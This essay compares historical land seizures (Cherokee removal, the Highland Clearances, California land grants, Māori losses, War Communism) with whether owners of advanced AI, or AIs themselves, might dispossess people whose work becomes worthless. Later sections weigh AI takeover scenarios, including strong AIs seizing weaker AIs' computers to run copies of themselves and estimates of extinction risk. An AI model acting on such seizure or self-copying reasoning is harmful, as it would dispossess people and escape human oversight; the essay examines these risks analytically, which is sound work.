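Jefferson's letters show how the coercion was meant to work. In *To Benjamin Hawkins* (1803), he predicted "a coincidence of interests" between Indians with spare land and settlers who needed it. Nine days later, he was blunter in *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, a letter to the governor of the Indiana Territory. Government trading posts would undercut private traders by selling at cost. Influential Indians would run up debts there, and when they could not pay, they would become willing to give up land. Jefferson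 promised "effectual protection" against white wrongdoers, but he also wrote that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If an Indian nation took up arms, he wrote, the government should seize all its land and drive its people across the Mississippi. The historian Michael Oberg thinks this letter sums up Jefferson's Indian policy better than almost any other.

Debt worked much as Jefferson described, though the creditors were often private firms. In 1805 the Choctaw ceded about 4 million acres for roughly $50,000, nearly all of which went to a trading company they owed. The price was little more than a cent an acre, when the government was charging settlers at least two dollars. The Choctaw had gained from individual purchases but lost land through the debts they built up.

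The contrast between the two presidents is therefore weaker than Assadi suggests. Jefferson was president when the federal government promised Georgia an end to Indigenous land rights, and he proposed moving eastern nations west as early as 1803. In a passage excerpted in Perlego's *Indian Removal Act*, Banner describes removal as largely a continuation of earlier policy, since officials still went to great trouble to obtain signatures on treaties. Jackson did make an important change by letting a state overrun land that federal treaties protected, and his successor, Martin Van Buren, sent the army to remove the owners.

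Jefferson's plan also wrongly assumed that Native people who took up farming would find their forests useless and sell them. The Cherokee ceded land several times up to 1819, but then refused to sell any more. Farming had given them houses, fields and a government to defend. Assadi says that the policy worked, but means only that it turned the Cherokee into farmers.

Even if the plan had worked as Jefferson hoped, nations would have kept only about a tenth of their land. In the earlier example with AI equal to 9,900 workers, people who kept a tenth of their land would have an income of 55, down from 100. They would need better technology to make up the difference, just as Jefferson expected the Cherokee to use ploughs.

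Whether removal served American interests depends on whose interests one counts, because planters and speculators took most of the profit while taxpayers and soldiers bore most of the burden. The war to remove the Seminole from Florida lasted from 1835 to 1842, killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost about $30 million, roughly a year's federal budget, which supports Assadi's view. But Jenkins and Gray (2023) find that southern landowners and politicians pushed for removal to open land for slavery and cotton, and they succeeded. American cotton production rose from about 0.7 million bales in 1830 to more than 2 million in 1850, much of it from land that the Creek, Choctaw and Chickasaw had lost.

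The damage to American credibility is harder to measure. Distrust probably prolonged some wars, but Indigenous nations kept signing treaties with the United States until Congress ended the practice in 1871, often because refusing was worse. A shortage of police was only part of the problem, since the government sent 7,000 troops to expel the Cherokee and could have sent some of them earlier to remove the intruders.

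It is hard to tell whether Jackson hated Indians. Assadi suspects that he did because of his wars against them, but does not remember the details. Jackson called the people of the South-East "a few savage hunters" in 1830, but Cherokee and Choctaw soldiers had fought under him, and he had adopted an Indian son. A president who felt no hatred but cared more about white voters than about treaties could have adopted the same policy. The financiers are a clearer case of indifference. Wall Street investors put money into companies that speculated in Indigenous land, and Saunt was struck that they never commented on the morality of these investments.

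### The Highland Clearances

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands removed people who were largely of their own nation and religion. Between the late eighteenth century and the 1850s, many of them, including hereditary clan chiefs, evicted small tenants to make room for sheep. The Countess of Sutherland and her English husband owned the largest estate. Historians estimate that the couple removed between 6,000 and 10,000 people from its inland valleys between 1807 and 1821, when about 24,000 people lived in the county. Their agents burned roof timbers to stop families from moving back. One agent, Patrick Sellar, stood trial in 1816 over deaths during an eviction in Strathnaver, on land he had leased for his own sheep. The jury acquitted him, and the estate carried out even larger evictions in 1819.

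The landlords evicted the small tenants mainly for higher rent, since a sheep farmer could often pay several times as much. The Sutherlands already had one of the largest incomes in Britain. They also believed they were improving the region, and they spent heavily on roads and on coastal villages where the evicted families were supposed to take up fishing.

Events in the Hebrides help separate the effects of money from those of cultural distance. Around 1810, kelp, the ash of burnt seaweed, sold for about £20 a ton. Landlords there needed people to gather and burn the seaweed, and they had supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. By the 1830s the price had fallen to about £3, and in 1846 the potato crop failed. Landlords now paid for their tenants' passage to Canada, and some forced them onto the ships. The islanders' labour had lost most of its value, but they had not become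 more culturally distant from their landlords. Some estates had also changed hands, so part of the shift came from new owners rather than from landlords changing their minds.

Landlords and tenants had some cultural differences. Most tenants spoke Gaelic, which the countess did not, and Sellar compared their position to that of the "Aborigines" in America. Contempt could evidently develop alongside a profitable plan, even toward people of the same kingdom and church.

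The Clearances are a weaker test of whether shared culture protects property. Many tenants believed that their families had a hereditary right to clan land, but the law recognised only the landlord's title. Legally, they were tenants outbid for their land, like Cheyenne Buerger in Texas. English landlords who enclosed common fields also acted legally. Shared nationhood may also have softened the outcome. The Sutherlands resettled many people within the county, and its population did not fall. In 1886, after rent strikes and an extension of the vote, Parliament gave Highland smallholders secure tenancies. The Cherokee were not resettled nearby and received no remedy within two generations.

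### Owners of AI and the people around them

Hostility seems much less likely among owners of advanced AI than among white Georgians in 1830. The owners speak the same languages as many of the people whose work AI could replace, went to school with some of them, and are related to others. For most owners, *H* is probably close to zero, and *M* is well above zero when the person who would lose a home is a cousin or a former classmate. These ties are much weaker across borders, and a shareholder in California may not know anyone in Malawi.

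Indifference is a greater danger, because investors can profit from a company without ever meeting the people it harms, as the New York financiers did. If nobody is hostile, owners gain from seizure unless *M* is larger than *L* − *C* − *P* − *T*. As AI multiplies, *L* rises and *T* shrinks, as in the earlier worked example, so sympathy that protected people at first might not be enough later. But very rich owners may care less about each further gain, so a little sympathy might be enough to protect people. The Sutherlands' case is a reason not to rely on this, since they were rich and still wanted higher rents.

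Owners of AI could also adopt a new theory of ownership. *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013) describes settlers' belief that they had earned the land through work as an "all-weather rationale" for taking it. If land should belong to whoever makes it most productive, the owners of AGI would have a better claim than any human farmer. This argument requires no racial prejudice, and it might appeal to people who sincerely want to end hunger. Nothing suggests that owners widely hold this view now, but the history gives little reason to expect that to protect people once a great deal of money depends on adopting it.

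Developers train current AI models on huge amounts of human writing, and Assadi does not find the models' culture alien. Assadi thinks most leading models have values closer to Assadi's own than the average person does. If owners ordered a seizure, such models might refuse to help, as some soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Their refusal would protect people only while the owners could not retrain them or replace them with more obedient models.

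Training on human writing might also pass human hatreds on to AI. Filan asked whether an AI centrally concerned with humans might be more likely to hate them than one with random values. Assadi called this plausible but did not believe it, partly because efforts to align AI seem to be working. Assadi gave hostility to China as an example of a dangerous value that models might pick up from people.

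Assadi also concedes that an AI that saw humans as Jackson saw the Indians would be dangerous even with property rights, but adds that this is not the usual worry about AI. That may be true of AIs acting for themselves, which many writers expect to be indifferent to people rather than hostile. It is less reassuring when humans own the AI, because many people have hated a group enough to harm it even when doing so harmed themselves.

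A single owner of advanced AI might be enough to start the dispossession of other humans. Filan imagined many AIs, each with a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and suggested that the first seizure would make others more likely. The same reasoning applies to human owners. If 100 owners each had that chance and chose independently, there would be about a 39 percent chance that at least one would try. Assadi found the possibility of a chain reaction "somewhat concerning" but replied that the other owners might police the offender, as the United States should have policed intruders on Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that the United States would have had difficulty policing Andrew Jackson because he was its president.

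## Shared citizenship

The Cherokee could not vote against Andrew Jackson, and Georgia's courts would not let them testify against white people. Most Americans whose work AI might replace can vote, sue and testify. If Indigenous nations lost their land because they lacked these rights, shared citizenship is a relevant difference for people who live under the same government as the owners of advanced AI.

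These rights raise *P*, the penalty a taker can expect, in the earlier inequality. Voters can remove a politician who allows a seizure. People with standing, the right to bring a case, can ask a judge to stop it, and they are more likely to win if they can testify. Citizens are usually also entitled to public support, such as pensions and schools. Public support would not stop anyone from taking their property, but it could feed people whose wages had fallen below subsistence.

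### Indigenous people in American courts

Georgia's 1828 law barring Cherokee testimony also kept Indians from being a party to any lawsuit involving a white man, according to *Georgia Legislative Acts*. The ethnologist James Mooney describes a later law that voided contracts between white men and Indians unless two white witnesses confirmed them, which in practice cancelled most of what white men owed Indians. A Cherokee family could keep 160 acres, but without a deed and only as long as the legislature allowed it.

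The Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia. The Constitution let the court hear disputes between a state and a foreign state, so the nation had to show that it was a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the Cherokee were a state, with a government and treaties, but not that they were foreign. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared them to wards of a guardian, so the nation could not sue. This left it worse off in this respect than foreigners, since a French merchant could sue an American in federal court. Marshall also doubted that judges should try to restrain Georgia's "physical force."

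A year later the court did rule on Georgia's laws, because a citizen had broken one. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, had refused to get the licence that Georgia required of white people living among the Cherokee, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years of hard labour. The Cherokee Nation hired his lawyers. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall wrote that the Cherokee were a separate nation with legitimate title to their territory, and the court struck down the laws.

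Standing was therefore enough to get a ruling but not to get it enforced. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the state refused to release the missionaries, and Jackson wrote that the court "cannot coerce Georgia to yield to its mandate". Worcester stayed in prison for another ten months, although he was a white citizen who had won in the highest court. But Americans elsewhere criticised his imprisonment so widely that Georgia repealed the law and pardoned him. The Cherokee also had sympathisers, but public pressure did not save their land.

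Leaving the tribe did not make an Indigenous person a citizen. In April 1880 John Elk, a Winnebago man who had settled in Omaha, Nebraska, tried to register to vote, and the registrar refused. Elk sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which grants citizenship to people born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two in *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884). The majority compared people born into tribes to the children of foreign ambassadors and held that Elk could not become a citizen without the government's consent. He could not apply for naturalisation either, because the law covered only white people and people of African descent.

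Over the next forty years many Indigenous people became citizens through military service, marriage or the allotment of tribal land. In 1924 the U.S. Congress declared all the others citizens and added that citizenship would not impair anyone's right to tribal or other property.

Several states still kept Native Americans from voting. *Hidden Citizens* (McCoy, 2021) describes the different ways Arizona, New Mexico and Utah did this. In 1928, Arizona's supreme court excluded people living on reservations, and it did not reverse itself until 1948 (Bassett, 2011). In New Mexico, a losing candidate for lieutenant governor tried to have votes from the Navajo reservation thrown out after the 1960 election. The state's supreme court rejected the attempt 18 months later (Library of Congress, *Native American Voting Rights*).

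Most of the land was gone by 1924, so this history cannot show whether earlier citizenship would have saved it. Better evidence comes from people who were citizens while they still had land.

### Mexican landowners in California

The 1848 treaty that ended the Mexican-American War allowed Mexicans who stayed in California to become American citizens. It promised in general terms to respect their property, but American legislators removed an article that specifically protected land grants, according to the Homestead Museum's *On This Day* (2018).

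Under the Land Act of 1851, anyone holding a Spanish or Mexican grant had two years to present it to a three-member commission or lose the land to the public domain. Both the owner and the government could appeal to the federal courts. Owners filed 813 claims, and commissioners and judges eventually confirmed about 600 of them, covering nearly nine million acres.

Claims took an average of 17 years to settle and often required lawyers, translators and surveyors, according to the National Archives. Many owners sold land to pay these fees. José Rafael Gonzalez got his final title in 1867 after 15 years. By then a drought had killed more than 5,000 cattle, and two years later he sold the ranch. Debt was especially dangerous because lenders charged several percent a month. In 1861 Julio Verdugo, whose ranch included much of what is now Glendale, borrowed $3,445 at 3 percent a month. By 1869 he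 owed $58,750, and he lost nearly all his land.

More than 300,000 newcomers had arrived by 1860, and many settled on the ranches. *History of Public Land Law Development* explains that they thought it unjust for one person to claim up to 48,000 acres of undeveloped land and readily concluded that the claims were fraudulent, as many were. They also far outnumbered the Mexican landowners at the polls.

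Curry (2016) notes in *Northern California* that few historians dispute that corrupt legal and political systems cost the Mexican elite their land. But drought and falling cattle prices would have ruined some ranchers even with secure titles, and the Act imposed the same delays on Americans who had bought ranches. The confirmation rate also suggests that standing in court helped owners, and those who could afford to wait usually won.

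The Indigenous people of California, whom the new state did not treat as citizens, fared far worse. American officials negotiated 18 treaties with them in 1851 and 1852 that would have reserved more than seven million acres for them, but the Senate refused to ratify any. State law barred Indigenous people from testifying against whites. Their numbers fell from about 150,000 to about 30,000 in a generation, partly because the state paid militias that killed them. Wealth explains some of the gap between the two groups, but citizenship very likely mattered too.

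### Māori seats and flooded reservations

Māori had the rights of British subjects under the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840. From 1867 they also had four reserved seats in New Zealand's House of Representatives, and every Māori man could vote for these seats 12 years before every European man could vote. They still lost most of their land. Their share of the North Island fell from about four fifths in 1860 to around two fifths in 1890 and little more than a quarter by 1910. The government confiscated some of the land after the wars of the 1860s, and much of the rest was sold under land laws that Māori members opposed.

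Māori held four seats in a House of more than seventy members, too few to block those laws. They were nearly a fifth of the population, so they would have had about 14 seats if seats had been allocated by population. Settlers who wanted land could still have outvoted them.

American dams are a test of how well citizenship protected Native Americans' land after 1924. The Garrison Dam in North Dakota, which the Army Corps of Engineers began in the 1940s, flooded about 152,000 acres of the Fort Berthold reservation, including nearly all its farmland. Some 325 Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara families had to move. Congress paid $12.6 million, then added $149 million in 1992, effectively admitting that the first payment had been too small. The Corps had changed its plans to keep the reservoir out of Williston, a mostly white town upstream. People in both places were American citizens, but the townspeople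 had more political influence.

The Seneca Nation went to court to stop the Kinzua Dam, which was meant to protect Pittsburgh from floods. A 1794 treaty guaranteed their land in western New York. In 1958 a federal appeals court held that Congress could override the treaty, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The reservoir covered about 10,000 acres, roughly a third of the Allegany reservation, and displaced some 600 people. The Seneca received $15 million.

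The government can take any citizen's land for a public purpose if it pays, and dams also displaced many white farmers. Citizenship gave the Seneca a hearing and a payment but no right to refuse. The autarky guarantee depends on being able to refuse.

### The Alaska settlement

Six years after the Kinzua Dam was finished, Congress treated Indigenous citizens in Alaska much more generously. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 gave them 44 million acres, about 12 percent of the state, and $962.5 million. In return, it ended their claims to everything else. By Farrell and colleagues' measure, tribes further south that still had land held an average of 2.6 percent of their former area.

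The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867 without settling who owned the land. After statehood in 1959, the new state began choosing the roughly 100 million acres that Congress had promised it, and Native groups filed claims to most of Alaska. In 1966 the Secretary of the Interior, Stewart Udall, stopped transferring land until Congress resolved the claims. Drillers struck oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, and the following year companies paid the state $900 million for leases. The companies needed a pipeline across land that Native villages claimed. In 1970 a federal judge blocked a permit for the construction road at one of those villages, and the companies began lobbying Congress for a settlement.

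Alaska Natives and the Seneca could both vote. The Alaska Natives' claims were legally weaker than the Seneca's, which rested on a treaty, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1955 that Congress could extinguish claims like the Alaska Natives' without paying. The most important difference was probably the cost of delay. Every month without clear title cost the oil companies money, so they wanted Congress to pay, whereas the engineers at Kinzua could condemn the Seneca's land and keep building. James Bay was similar to Alaska, in that the Cree got an agreement after a short-lived court order.

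It also helped that Alaska Natives made up about a sixth of the state's population, enough to swing elections. Attitudes had changed since the 1950s, and President Nixon had endorsed tribal self-government in 1970. With so few cases, nobody can separate these effects from the effect of pressure to build the pipeline.

The price was still low. It came to about $3 for each of the roughly 320 million acres that Native people gave up, and about ten cents for each barrel of oil that the companies then expected to get from Prudhoe Bay. Native people's bargaining power was also fragile. When environmental groups kept blocking the pipeline in court, Congress passed a law in 1973 that ended most of the litigation.

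Alaska Natives had bargaining power even though the oil companies hardly needed their labour. A town that can withhold a permit from a data centre has some of the same power, but a worker replaced by AI lacks it unless the worker's consent is needed for something else.

### American voters and AI firms

In California, New Zealand and North Dakota, voters who gained from the taking of land or did not mind it outnumbered the citizens who lost it. The owners of advanced AI are a small minority of American voters, and most American households own their homes. A general law allowing AI firms to take people's homes would therefore face far more opposition than the Land Act of 1851 did, so votes protect people better against the owners of AI than they did against settlers.

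Votes protect people less well against losses that come one district at a time, because a majority might accept each loss even if it would never accept all of them together. Most Pennsylvanians had nothing to lose from flooding the Seneca reservation, and most Virginians have nothing to lose if Caroline County takes Cory Garrett's land for its water plant.

For now, the American government can overrule AI firms quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. No government had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI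 limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely.

These events show that owners of AI are still subject to the state. They are weaker evidence that voters control those owners, because the president's officials acted without a new law from Congress. An executive order ten days earlier had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or favour a firm in which his family had invested. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework for reviewing models was still unpublished in October.

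*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, has sued to obtain the framework. The Cherokee Nation could not have brought such a case in 1831. But *Worcester* shows that winning a case may change little if the president will not cooperate. A president who can block a powerful model could protect the public from its owners, or make a private bargain with them. Owners might also hold back for fear that a state that seized other people's property could seize theirs.

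### Governments that no longer need workers

Votes might also count for less once a government no longer depends on voters' work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments have treated citizens well largely because they needed them. Educated, healthy workers produce more and pay more tax, and leaders cannot run an economy or an army without people. Citizens can therefore demand schools, courts and freedoms in return. With AGI, the government could fund itself by taxing AI firms and defend itself with machines. Spending on people would no longer bring it revenue, and people could no longer threaten to withhold their work.

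Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of some governments with large oil or mineral revenues to neglect their people. The change in revenue would be large, because individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue today.

But oil states differ greatly. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 a year, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that rulers spend on people when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion. This supports Drago and Laine's emphasis on bargaining power, but it also means labour is not the only source of that power. Automated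 police and armies could remove the threat of revolt as well.

The main reply is that countries with strong institutions avoid the resource curse. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2018), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, find that resource wealth need not weaken a country's ability to raise taxes, and that the outcome depends on the political institutions the country had before it became rich. If the same is true of AI, people in established democracies have reason for optimism. However, the study covers tax systems in developing countries and provides little evidence on whether governments spend the money on their people.

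Norway is the usual example. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a fund for the whole country. But Norway has always needed workers. The fund pays for between a fifth and a quarter of government spending, and most of the rest comes from taxing people and businesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) makes a related distinction between having abundant resources and depending on them, and lists Australia, Canada and the United States among the countries that are rich in resources but not dependent on them. We therefore cannot learn from these democracies what happens when a government stops relying on its citizens' work.

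Alaska comes closer. It has had no income tax since 1980, and for decades oil paid for most of the state's budget. Since 1982 the state has also paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, whether or not they work. Voters have defended the dividend fiercely, but since 2016 governors and legislators have repeatedly paid less than the original formula required so that they could fund other spending. The 2025 dividend was $1,000. Alaskans have kept an income from oil even though the state has not needed to tax their wages, but that income has been less secure than the original law promised. They also live under a federal government that taxes work and would be hard for any state politician to defy.

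Retired people are further evidence that a large group of voters can keep a claim on public money after employers have stopped needing their labour. They do little paid work, yet Social Security and Medicare, the main American programmes for them, take up more than a third of federal spending, and politicians are reluctant to cut either. This is only a partial answer to Drago and Laine, because working people pay for these programmes and expect to use them one day.

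A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, and that nobody has shown that good institutions alone saved Norway. This objection weakens both the reassurance about AI drawn from Norway's institutions and the warning drawn from the Congo's minerals. Smith and Waldner report in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that some researchers define the political resource curse as a loss of democracy and others as the longer survival of existing autocracies.

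Drago and Laine want stronger democratic institutions, but *The Intelligence Curse* warns that these would not be stable alone, because leaders might change them once they no longer needed the public. So it also recommends technology that keeps people economically useful and gives ordinary users control of AI. Laws and ownership stakes that citizens secure while governments still need their work are more likely to last than any they demand afterwards.

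### People outside the owners' countries

About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, and most people elsewhere cannot vote there. China, the other country with a large share of the world's AI computing capacity, does not hold competitive elections for its national government. Even if American voters kept firm control of American AI firms, they might use that control mainly for their own benefit.

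The order of June 2026 applied based on nationality, so it covered foreigners everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that when the Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos, it exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff. Foreign customers had no representative in Congress to bargain for them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarized the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI."

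Public support also depends heavily on citizenship. Before the cuts of 2025, the United States spent about 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid and about a fifth on Social Security. If it taxed AI firms to pay every American an income, a Malawian whose export job had disappeared would have no claim on the money. The Gulf states already divide oil income this way. In Kuwait, citizens get free health care and mostly hold well-paid government jobs, while foreigners, who make up about two thirds of the population and do much of the work, get far less. Even citizens cannot be certain of keeping these benefits, because Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of citizenship since 2024.

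Foreigners today have some protections that the Cherokee lacked. They can own shares in American firms and sue in American courts, and most live in a state that other governments recognise. Malawi can tax a mine, refuse a data centre or look for a better offer from China. Many Indigenous nations lost this kind of leverage from competing powers when France withdrew in 1763. A small country's bargaining power would also fall if either the United States or China won the competition in AI, or if the two agreed not to bid against each other.

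## Whether a common property system restrains the strong

People who have no vote in the owners' country may still hold property under the same laws as the owners. Assadi argues that such a common property system would restrain the strong even if everyone else's work became worthless. The argument has five steps and concerns AIs that act for themselves and own property alongside people.

1. Property is a convention. Each holder respects other people's holdings and expects the same in return, and every complex economy depends on this.
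2. If one group loses everything, every other group learns that it could be next.
3. People who fear seizure work and invest less, so even those who keep their property find less to buy.
4. This loss is larger than what the takers gain.
5. Those strong enough to seize the property of people who produce nothing will therefore leave it alone.

Game theorists call such a convention a focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. Assadi thinks the convention can work without affection between strong and weak, a balance of force, or trade. If so, it could protect people even after *T*, the gain from trading with them, had fallen to zero. The penalty for seizure, *P*, would come from the damage to the taker's own wealth.

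### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not seize Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. They could defeat it in a war. They could also strip Alaskans of their rights legally, since 38 states can ratify a constitutional amendment. Assadi grants that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't do this is that everyone else would start to fear for their own property.

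Alaska is an easy case, though. A trillion dollars is less than 1 percent of American household wealth, and would come to about $3,000 each if divided among all other Americans. If the victims held a large share of all wealth, the temptation to take their property would be much greater.

Assadi's evidence that seizure leads to collapse comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' grain and suppressed private trade, a policy historians call War Communism. In the interview with Filan, Assadi said industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. He also said Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people.

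Historians' figures mostly agree on the scale of the decline. The economic historian Alec Nove put the 1921 output of large-scale industry at 79 percent below its 1913 level, and that of all industry, including small workshops, at 69 percent below. Markevich and Harrison, in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, report that money wages fell to about 4 percent of their pre-war value, a much steeper drop than Assadi reports, though workers also lived on barter and existing stocks of goods. They estimate that national income per head was 77 percent of its 1913 level in 1917, 41 percent in 1919 and 37 percent in 1921.

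More than a third of the fall therefore came before War Communism. Markevich and Harrison blame the rest more on the confiscations than on the fighting. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the fiercest battles, and output fell most in the sectors the state took over. Peasants who expected to lose any surplus had no reason to grow one, and this, along with bad weather and the war, helped cause the famine of 1921.

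The recovery fits Assadi's argument less well. From 1921 the government let peasants and small traders sell for profit again, but it did not restore the landlords' estates or return large industry to its former owners. By 1927–28 income per head had climbed back to 97 percent of its 1913 level, though it was still about a quarter below its pre-war trend. The economy needed secure property for producers, but it recovered a long way without restoring the property of those who had lived on rents and dividends. Stalin extended the seizures to the peasants at the end of the decade, as Assadi would expect, but fear of this had not prevented the recovery.

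### A line between workers and everyone else

Filan's main objection rests on the same distinction. An American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but an AI that does valuable work is not in the position of a human who does none. AIs could therefore seize the property of everyone who produces nothing and leave every worker's alone. Investment would continue because the investors' own property would be safe.

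Alaska's own history supports Filan. When Congress ended most Alaska Native land claims cheaply in 1971, homeowners in Ohio had no reason to fear losing their own property. Japan is a closer parallel to the future that Assadi describes, in which people live on rents and investments. In the late 1940s the Japanese government, under American occupation, bought about a third of the country's farmland from landlords and sold it to tenants. Inflation made the payments to landlords almost worthless. Japan's economy then grew faster than almost any other country's for two decades.

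Assadi replies that working AIs will expect to become useless themselves. Suppose the weakest AIs still earn wages. Better models will replace them, and they will then have to live on their savings. If they help to take the property of useless humans, they set a precedent that will ruin them later. This incentive could protect humans' property even if nobody cares about humans, provided that AI keeps improving and each generation can foresee its own replacement.

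Filan asked about AIs that have no such fear, perhaps because they are as good as AIs can get. Suppose they do 60 percent of the work and weaker AIs do 40 percent. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might go on strike if they saw humans lose everything, or demand higher wages for the added risk. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Human conquerors cannot do this, and the ability makes conquest more tempting. Assadi countered that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that an economy will always need small, cheap models for simple work.

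The disagreement comes down to how likely it is that one seizure will make all property insecure. Suppose people who own no advanced AI receive a share *h* of total income, and the owners could take all of it. Let *q* be the chance that the seizure frightens everyone else, and *d* the share of total income lost if it does. The owners have 1 − *h* if they hold back and can expect 1 − *qd* if they do not. Ignoring the cost of force and any legal penalty, seizure pays when

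*qd* < *h*.

Russian income per head roughly halved after 1917, which would make *d* one half. If everyone else's share is 5 percent, the owners should hold back if they see more than a one-in-ten chance of such a collapse, which is a strong restraint. If the share is 50 percent, as it nearly was in the earlier example where land earned half of income, only a near-certain collapse would deter them.

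If everybody trusts the line, *q* is close to zero. Each seizure that isn't followed by a collapse also gives the owners evidence that *q* is low, which is one way to understand Filan's worry that the first breach makes later ones easier.

The calculation also treats the owners as one party. If a hundred equal owners share 95 percent of income and one of them seizes the remaining 5 percent, that owner's share rises from 0.95 to 5.95 percent of total income. Even if the economy then halves, the taker ends up with about three times as much as before, while the other 99 lose half of what they had. Fear of collapse therefore gives the others a reason to punish the taker, but does little to deter the taker directly.

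Assadi describes a problem of this kind in Virginia. After Nat Turner led a slave revolt there in 1831, the state's legislators debated whether slavery had become too dangerous to keep, and somebody compared it to farming tigers, which might profit the farmer but endangers the neighbours. Virginia kept slavery. The Portuguese Inquisition is a similar case. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) quotes at length the historian Pieter Emmer, who describes how the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. This is the spreading fear that Assadi predicts. But the Inquisition kept what it seized while the country's merchants bore the cost, and the confiscations went on for generations.

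### When the owners are human

Some of Assadi's argument becomes stronger when humans own the AI. These owners are already in the property system, so no law has to change to include them. AGI would also make their own work worthless. Founders and shareholders would then live entirely on what they legally own, as a retired teacher lives on a pension fund, so a rule that only producers may own things would take their property too. They also have children and ageing parents, many of whom will not control an AI firm. Assadi hesitates to rely on AIs wanting to retire, but most people hope to live on their savings one day.

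Other parts of the restraint become weaker. Owned AIs have no savings to protect and no wages to strike over, so the threat of a general strike disappears. The other human owners could still refuse to lend to or trade with an owner who seized property. Whether they would depends on how much they need the economy outside their own firms, and on whether they see the victims as being in a position like their own.

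Assadi also compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is vastly better organised than the man but does not take his cart. Both started out in the same property system, and Assadi expects this to protect humans even from AIs whose dealings they cannot understand. The comparison suits human owners of AI well, since Amazon is one. But Amazon is subject to police and courts that it does not control, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do without them.

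Assadi's argument assumes many AIs with different abilities, and progress slow enough that they come to depend on human institutions before they could do without them. A single AI that outgrew the whole economy in a few days would not need to reassure anyone. To estimate that danger, Assadi used *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress can accelerate by itself. Assadi thought *r* was about as likely as not to be above 1 for AI, but expected shortages of chips and data to slow progress anyway, and put the chance of a software explosion at 5 to 10 percent. Assadi also put the chance of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps double that if they do not.

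A firm or government could likewise get so far ahead that it no longer needed other investors. Rulers may also attack property while they still depend on the economy. The Bolsheviks did so because they expected abolishing it to make Russia rich, and Assadi quotes Trotsky's recollection that Lenin expected this to take half a year.

### Conquered people who kept their land

If Assadi is right, conquerors should often have left property alone. Assadi says they did, and that total expropriation was rare. That is not very reassuring, because even a Native American tribe that lost nearly all its land would not count as a case of total expropriation. The cases are more useful for learning why conquerors held back.

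Tlaxcala, a state east of the Aztec capital, kept its own council and much of its land after the Spanish conquest, and the Crown did not grant individual Spaniards the right to its people's tribute and labour. But the Crown was rewarding Cortés's most important ally, whose warriors it had needed and might need again. The Tlaxcalans still had to pay tribute in maize, and Spanish estates spread across much of the province over the following century, partly because Tlaxcalan nobles sold land to Spaniards.

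Assadi adds that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. This is true of some of Moctezuma's descendants, who helped the Spanish govern, but their titles did not help the farmers whose tribute supported them.

In British India, more than 500 princes still ruled about two fifths of the land in 1947, which saved Britain the expense of governing it. They are also the best historical support for Assadi's second step. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, refusing to recognise adopted sons. In 1856 it also took the rich kingdom of Awadh, where many of its soldiers came from. Other rulers and landholders could see that they might be next. In 1857 much of the Company's army in northern India mutinied, and some of the dispossessed joined in, including the Rani of Jhansi. The British won, but in 1858 Queen Victoria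 promised to respect the princes' rights and to seek no more territory.

Fear of being next did restrain the strong here, but it worked through soldiers the Company needed. Assadi names the ruling family of Hyderabad, which independent India, not Britain, removed from power in 1948. The last ruler kept palaces, jewels and a yearly payment from the state. India's constitution guaranteed such payments to former princes, who by then had no armies and were of little political use. Parliament abolished the payments in 1971.

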